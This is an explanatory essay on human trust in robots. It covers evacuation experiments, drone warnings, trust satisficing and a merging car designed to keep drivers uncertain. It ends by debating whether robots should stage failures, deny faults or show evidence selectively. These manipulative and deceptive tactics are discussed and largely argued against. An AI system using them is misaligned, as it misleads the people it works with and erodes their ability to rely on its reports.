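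Other explanations make it less clear that people trusted the robot too much. Wagner and colleagues report that many participants never noticed the exit sign because they were looking at the robot, so they saw only one way out and weren't choosing to trust the robot over the sign. Some participants also said they saw and smelled the smoke but did not feel in immediate danger, and several put it down to the experiment. They were right, since an ethics board would not have allowed a real fire. *Overtrusting robots*, by Aroyo, de Bruyne and colleagues, quotes a definition of overtrust as underestimating the chance that the robot will fail, the loss if it does, or both, and these participants had judged the loss correctly.

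The robot's directions may also have looked sensible. The smoke was in the hallway people had entered through, so an exit at the back could easily have seemed safer whatever they thought of the robot. A comparison group with smoke but no robot would show how many people would have chosen the back exit on their own.

Most participants noticed the robot's earlier mistake, so inattention can't explain the result. But they may have thought that a robot built for emergencies could still know where the exits were, even if it had got lost on the way to a meeting room. When the researchers asked about trust afterwards, 81% said that following the robot meant they trusted it. The researchers suspect that people inferred this trust from the fact that they had just followed the robot.

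Two other experiments show that compliance can be a poor measure of trust. In one that Wagner and colleagues describe, a robot asked people to let it into a locked dormitory. Fifteen of them thought it might be carrying a bomb, and 13 of the 15 let it in. In the other, by Salem and colleagues, a robot made odd requests of people in a home. Aroyo and colleagues report that faulty behaviour made the robot seem less reliable and trustworthy but did not affect whether people did as it asked. The evacuation experiment is therefore strong evidence that people will follow a robot that has just failed, but weaker evidence of how much they trust it.

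### Contrary results and later evacuations

In simulations, many people stopped using a robot after it failed once. Robinette, Howard and Wagner (2017), in *Effect of Robot Performance on Human–Robot Trust in Time-Critical Situations*, had people find their way through virtual mazes with or without a robot guide. In the emergency version, participants had 30 seconds to get out or their character would die. After the robot guided them badly in the first round, the share who chose it again fell by 50%, and the trust they reported fell by about as much. When a bonus of up to a dollar was at stake instead, the share fell by only 30%. Some people in that version kept using the robot even though they no longer trusted it, because they thought bad guidance was better than none.

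A later simulation was closer to the 2016 experiment. The robot took a roundabout route to a meeting room in an office building before an emergency began, and far fewer people followed it afterwards. The same sort of mistake had made almost no difference in a real building.

Real smoke could explain the difference, but the simulations also asked people whether they wanted the robot's help, while the robot in the building only pointed. Being asked reminds people that they can say no, which many of the 2016 participants may not have realised. Researchers could test this by having a robot in a smoky hallway ask, "Do you want to follow me?" If far fewer people then followed a robot that had got lost, designers could reduce overtrust by having robots ask that question.

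Other people also affect whether someone follows a robot. *Modeling Evacuee Behavior for Robot-Guided Emergency Evacuation* (2023) reports a simulation in which most participants followed a running crowd instead of the robot. Nayyar, Zoloty and colleagues (2020) found in *Exploring the Effect of Explanations during Robot-Guided Emergency Evacuation* that people in a simulated emergency were more inclined to follow a robot away from the crowd if it gave reasons. Whether such explanations saved lives or led to deaths would depend on whether the robot was going the right way.

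*Characterizing Evacuee Behavior during a Robot-Guided Evacuation* (Nayyar, Paik and colleagues, 2023) is the largest follow-up in a real building. The researchers set off a smoke alarm around 112 people who were not expecting it, and 95% followed a robot to a more distant, less familiar exit. This confirms that people follow robots in emergencies. But the study only compared individuals with groups and one robot with several, so it did not test whether people would also follow bad guidance. Following a working robot to a real exit is not overtrust, and the evidence for the central 2016 result still comes mainly from the original 42 people.

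*Investigating Human-Robot Overtrust During Crises* (Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, 2023) describes a virtual-reality experiment that addresses several of the rival explanations. The robot gives participants a short tour of a building, then follows them while they explore it freely for two minutes. It tells them they may leave by any exit. In a second building, the robot makes two obvious navigation errors before a gunman attacks. It then tells people to hide when they could escape, and finally tries to lead them towards the gunman and away from exits that others have used safely. In a comparison condition, the robot switches itself off when the shooting starts, which shows what people do without its advice. The researchers say that participants took the attack seriously and behaved much as people had in earlier experiments, but the paper gives no figures for how many followed the robot.

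### Warnings about relying too much

Robinette told R&D World that a robot needs to be able to tell people when not to trust it. The simplest way is to display its confidence constantly. *Adaptive trust calibration for human-AI collaboration* (Okamura and Yamada, 2020) tested whether a warning at the right moment works better.

In an online simulation, people flew a drone along a road and looked for potholes at a series of checkpoints. At each one, they could let the drone inspect the road or look at the picture themselves. The drone was right 90% of the time in good weather. After six checkpoints, a thunderstorm began and the drone's accuracy dropped to 50%. An indicator on the screen always showed how reliable the drone was.

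Their method defines overtrust as relying on the machine when one would do better oneself. It doesn't need to measure what people feel, because choosing the drone implies that they expect it to do better than they would. The program gave a warning if two conditions held:

- the person had just chosen the drone although their own success rate was higher than the drone's
- they had made the same mistake at one or both of the previous two checkpoints

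The warning appeared just after the choice, so it could affect only later choices. One group received no warning, and each of the other groups received a different kind.

| Warning | People | Inspected by hand, good weather | Inspected by hand, storm | Correct inspections, storm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 28 | 15% | 22% | 60% |
| Red warning sign | 18 | 11% | 37% | 62% |
| Falling tone | 22 | 20% | 42% | 65% |
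| "This choice might not be a good idea" | 29 | 17% | 63% | 72% |
| Drone with cartoon eyes | 19 | 20% | 37% | 62% |

The group without warnings barely changed its behaviour, even though it could hear the thunder and see the reliability indicator drop. The written sentence worked best. People who saw it inspected by hand significantly more often than those with no warning, and were significantly better at telling roads with potholes from roads without. The overall share of correct inspections did not differ significantly between the five groups, but the improvement is probably real. People were right about 86% of the time when they inspected by hand, so doing so more often should have raised accuracy from about 58% to 73%, close to what the table shows. The best group still left more than a third of its inspections to a drone that was no better than chance.

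The sentence was also the only warning that mentioned the choice. It came close to telling people what to do, so some may have shifted their reliance from the drone to the warning. To find out, researchers would need to include some false warnings and see whether people ignored them. Also, 78 of the 194 participants flew off course and didn't finish, which left as few as 18 in a group.

The method also needs accurate estimates of how well the machine and the person would perform at that moment. Okamura and Yamada had these because they controlled the weather, but a guide robot that failed to detect that it was lost would give no warning. Some people may also have used the drone in the storm because it was quicker. Okamura and Yamada suggest allowing for this by multiplying the person's success rate by a factor below 1 when they have other work to do. With a factor of 0.5, someone who is right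 86% of the time would be counted as right 43% of the time, so using a drone that is right half the time would no longer trigger a warning.

Later methods are more selective about when to show information. *Self-assessment in machines boosts human Trust* describes Pred-RC, which predicts how showing the machine's confidence would affect a person's reliance and uses that prediction to decide whether to show it. This should at least keep people from constantly watching an indicator.

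### Aiming for enough trust

Warnings try to correct the person's trust without changing the robot's job. In their 2026 chapter, Webb and Hunt propose changing the job as well. Their approach, trust satisficing, aims to keep trust good enough for the task instead of as high as possible. A robot can try to raise trust when it is too low for a task, or lower it when the task is beyond the robot's abilities. It can also give the person more control, so that the task requires less trust.

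Suppose an operator's trust in a robot is 0.6 on a scale from 0 to 1. The other figures below are invented for illustration.

| Task | Trust the task needs | Trust the robot deserves | What to do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Map an empty building alone | 0.4 | 0.8 | Carry on |
| Drive past civilians alone | 0.9 | 0.7 | Hand over control |
| Drive past civilians by remote control | 0.5 | 0.7 | Carry on |

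The proposal differs most from trust repair in the second row. An apology or a well-chosen explanation might raise her trust from 0.6 to 0.9, but the robot deserves only 0.7, so she would then overtrust it. Handing her the controls solves the problem without changing her opinion of the robot. Webb and Hunt also think that some decisions need more trust than a robot should ever have. If a robot surveying a building finds a civilian who needs help, they want a person to decide whether it should abandon the survey.

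Before the mission, the team would agree on when the robot's independence should change, who could change it and who would be responsible. During the mission, each robot would keep one model of how much it should trust its teammates and another of how much they trust it, and update both from evidence such as manual overrides. Afterwards, the team would use the recorded data to simulate what might have happened if the robot had acted differently.

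Most of this is untested. Webb and Hunt's own evidence is a study of 22 people with two rovers, which found that movement synchrony was associated with changes in trust. This supports synchrony as one possible input to the system. The researchers deliberately interrupted communication with the rovers, and one participant said afterwards, "Once you've broken the trust, there is no trust." If many people react like that, a robot may have little chance to restore trust during a mission, which is a reason to let it hand over control. But the rovers did not estimate anyone's trust, and they did not change their level of independence or hand back control in response to it.

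The closest test of handing over part of a job is the shelf-picking robot that Mangalindan and colleagues built, which asked its supervisor for help with hard items and scored better than one that always tried alone. That supervisor was already watching, but someone who has trusted a robot for an hour may not be. In the assembly experiment by Gombolay and colleagues, people who left the planning to the robot knew less about what their team was doing. A robot that returns control as soon as it struggles could therefore give the hardest part of the job to someone poorly prepared for it. Handing over a street earlier, before the civilians come into view, would give that person time to look around.

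### A car that keeps drivers guessing

In the merging experiment by Mun and colleagues (July 2026), the automated car was designed to influence what drivers believed it would do. Its system, BAIT, represents this belief as a number between 0 (the car will push in) and 1 (the car will give way).

The study's formulas assign each belief a penalty, and the planner searches for movements with the lowest penalty. With the experiment's weights and uncertainty measured in bits, the penalties are as follows.

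| Driver's belief that the car will give way | Penalty when favouring influence | Penalty when favouring trust |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 (it will probably push in) | 0.23 | 0.28 |
| 0.5 (no idea) | 0.05 | 0.93 |
| 0.9 (it will probably give way) | 0.39 | 0.20 |

A car that favours influence therefore does better by being unpredictable than by being openly assertive. The researchers checked this in simulation with a car that was assertive but predictable, and simulated drivers held it back as much as they did the car that gave way. They concluded that influence depends on predictability. However, they had programmed the simulated drivers to be cautious when unsure what the car would do and aggressive when sure, whether they expected it to be assertive or to give way, so the result mostly follows from that rule. The 30 human drivers never met the openly assertive car. It may be the version most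 worth testing, since it might keep its place on the road without confusing anyone.

The human drivers gave these median ratings from 1 to 7.

| | Predictable car | Adaptive car | Unpredictable car |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trust that it would behave safely | 5 | 3 | 2 |
| Comfort | 5 | 4 | 2 |
| Tension or unease | 3 | 5 | 5 |
| How far drivers got along the lane | Furthest | Less far | Less far |

The adaptive car made drivers just as tense as the unpredictable one. They also found it harder to anticipate than the predictable car, with a median rating of 4 compared with 6. Each rating came from a single statement written by the researchers, so the direction of the differences is more reliable than their size. Mun and colleagues also ran the adaptive system on a real vehicle, which merged successfully in ten repeated encounters with a human driver. This shows that the system can work in real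 time, but not how other drivers would feel about it.

The drivers in this study were not really the car's teammates, since they had not agreed to work with it and couldn't switch it off. Uncertainty is less useful among teammates, because a person who can't predict the robot can't plan around it. But influence could be useful when one teammate always makes the robot wait, as when a hurried colleague learns that a delivery robot will stop for anyone who walks toward it.

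### Whether a robot should steer trust

The car shapes a driver's belief to get through traffic. A robot could also steer a teammate's trust for her own good. It could fail on purpose so that she watches it more closely, deny a fault so that she keeps using it, or choose which evidence to show her.

The case for deliberately steering trust is that misplaced trust can hurt people. *Robot-Guided Evacuation as a Paradigm for Human-Robot Interaction Research* warns that people might follow a lost robot into danger, or waste time waiting for a robot before they leave. Honest warnings may not be enough. In the 2016 experiment, some people followed the robot after an experimenter had told them it was broken, and in the drone study an accurate indicator had little effect. If a robot arm often breaks glasses, seeing it drop a plastic bottle might lower a teammate's trust when a warning would not,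 and a dropped bottle is much less serious than a cut hand.

One argument against having a robot arm fail with a bottle on purpose is that it misleads its human teammate. She correctly concludes that the arm is bad with glasses, but only because she wrongly believes it is bad with bottles, and she may carry every bottle herself from then on. If she finds out, she can no longer rely on the arm's failures as evidence, because any later one might be staged too. The robot's designers have also decided for her how much risk to accept. She might have been willing to risk a cheap glass if someone had told her the odds.

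A staged failure is hard to justify when the robot can speak. In the drone study, a plain sentence at the right moment changed people's choices far more than a constant display did, so a robot should at least try that first. The argument for staging a failure is stronger when the robot has clearly warned someone, she has ignored the warning, and the harm would be serious. Even then, the robot could refuse to continue, which would protect her without misleading her.

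Denial is even harder to defend, because when the robot was at fault, a successful denial keeps trust high when it should fall. Denial is easiest to justify when a robot made a harmless mistake earlier but can now guide people out of a burning building. But in the simulated office evacuation, apologies and promises also persuaded people to follow the robot if it offered them while people were deciding whether to follow, so it would not have needed to lie.

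Selective display is different because a robot always has to choose what to show. Showing everything takes time, and in a fire it could take too long. Selective display can help people or mislead them, depending on how the robot chooses. In one of its settings, the search planner by Akash and colleagues showed the most evidence to people who seemed to trust it a great deal, which gave them a chance to catch its mistakes. A robot that showed evidence only when this would raise trust could mislead people with the same images, without making a false statement.

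Aroyo and colleagues argue that designers can also deceive people unintentionally, through negligence, for example when people credit a robot with intentions it doesn't have. Some writers reply that people deceive themselves, since they will see a mind in almost anything, but Aroyo and colleagues think responsible designers have to allow for that tendency. A label could mislead people in the same way. The words "Emergency Guide Robot" in large letters suggest that somebody has checked that the robot can guide people in an emergency, and the volunteers could believe this without anyone lying to them.

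### Disclosure and consent

Research on trust routinely involves some deception. The volunteers in 2016 did not know the experiment's purpose or that a person was controlling the robot. Ethics boards review such studies, and researchers often explain the deception afterwards, as they did in *Learning Evacuee Models from Robot-Guided Emergency Evacuation Experiments* (2023). A rescue worker whose robot fails on purpose during a mission would have neither an ethics review nor a later explanation unless her employer provided them.

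Consent in advance would partly answer the objection. A team could agree that its robot will sometimes stage a harmless failure, much as office workers accept fire drills without knowing the date. Each member would need to be able to refuse without losing their place on the team. The robot would also need to tell the team soon afterwards that the failure was a test. Otherwise, if it staged four failures for every real one, a teammate who saw it fail could reasonably assume an 80% chance that nothing was wrong.

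Consent does much less to justify denial, because if a robot announces that it may lie about its faults, nobody has a reason to believe it when it says it is working. Disclosure could answer most of the objection to selective display, because the robot can say it is showing a summary and let the person ask for the rest. But she may not have time to ask, so the summary still has to include anything that would change her decision.

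The unpredictable car is an unusual case because its method might still work if other drivers knew about it. A driver who knows that the car varies its behaviour still can't tell what it will do next, and she doesn't have to believe anything false. The better objection is that she never agreed to be kept uncertain in traffic. A notice on the car's bumper would inform her but wouldn't give her a choice.

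No study appears to have tested whether people who know about such methods still trust the robot, or whether the methods still work on them. Researchers could tell half the participants in an experiment beforehand that the robot may stage a failure, then record how closely both groups watch it and how quickly they react to a real failure.
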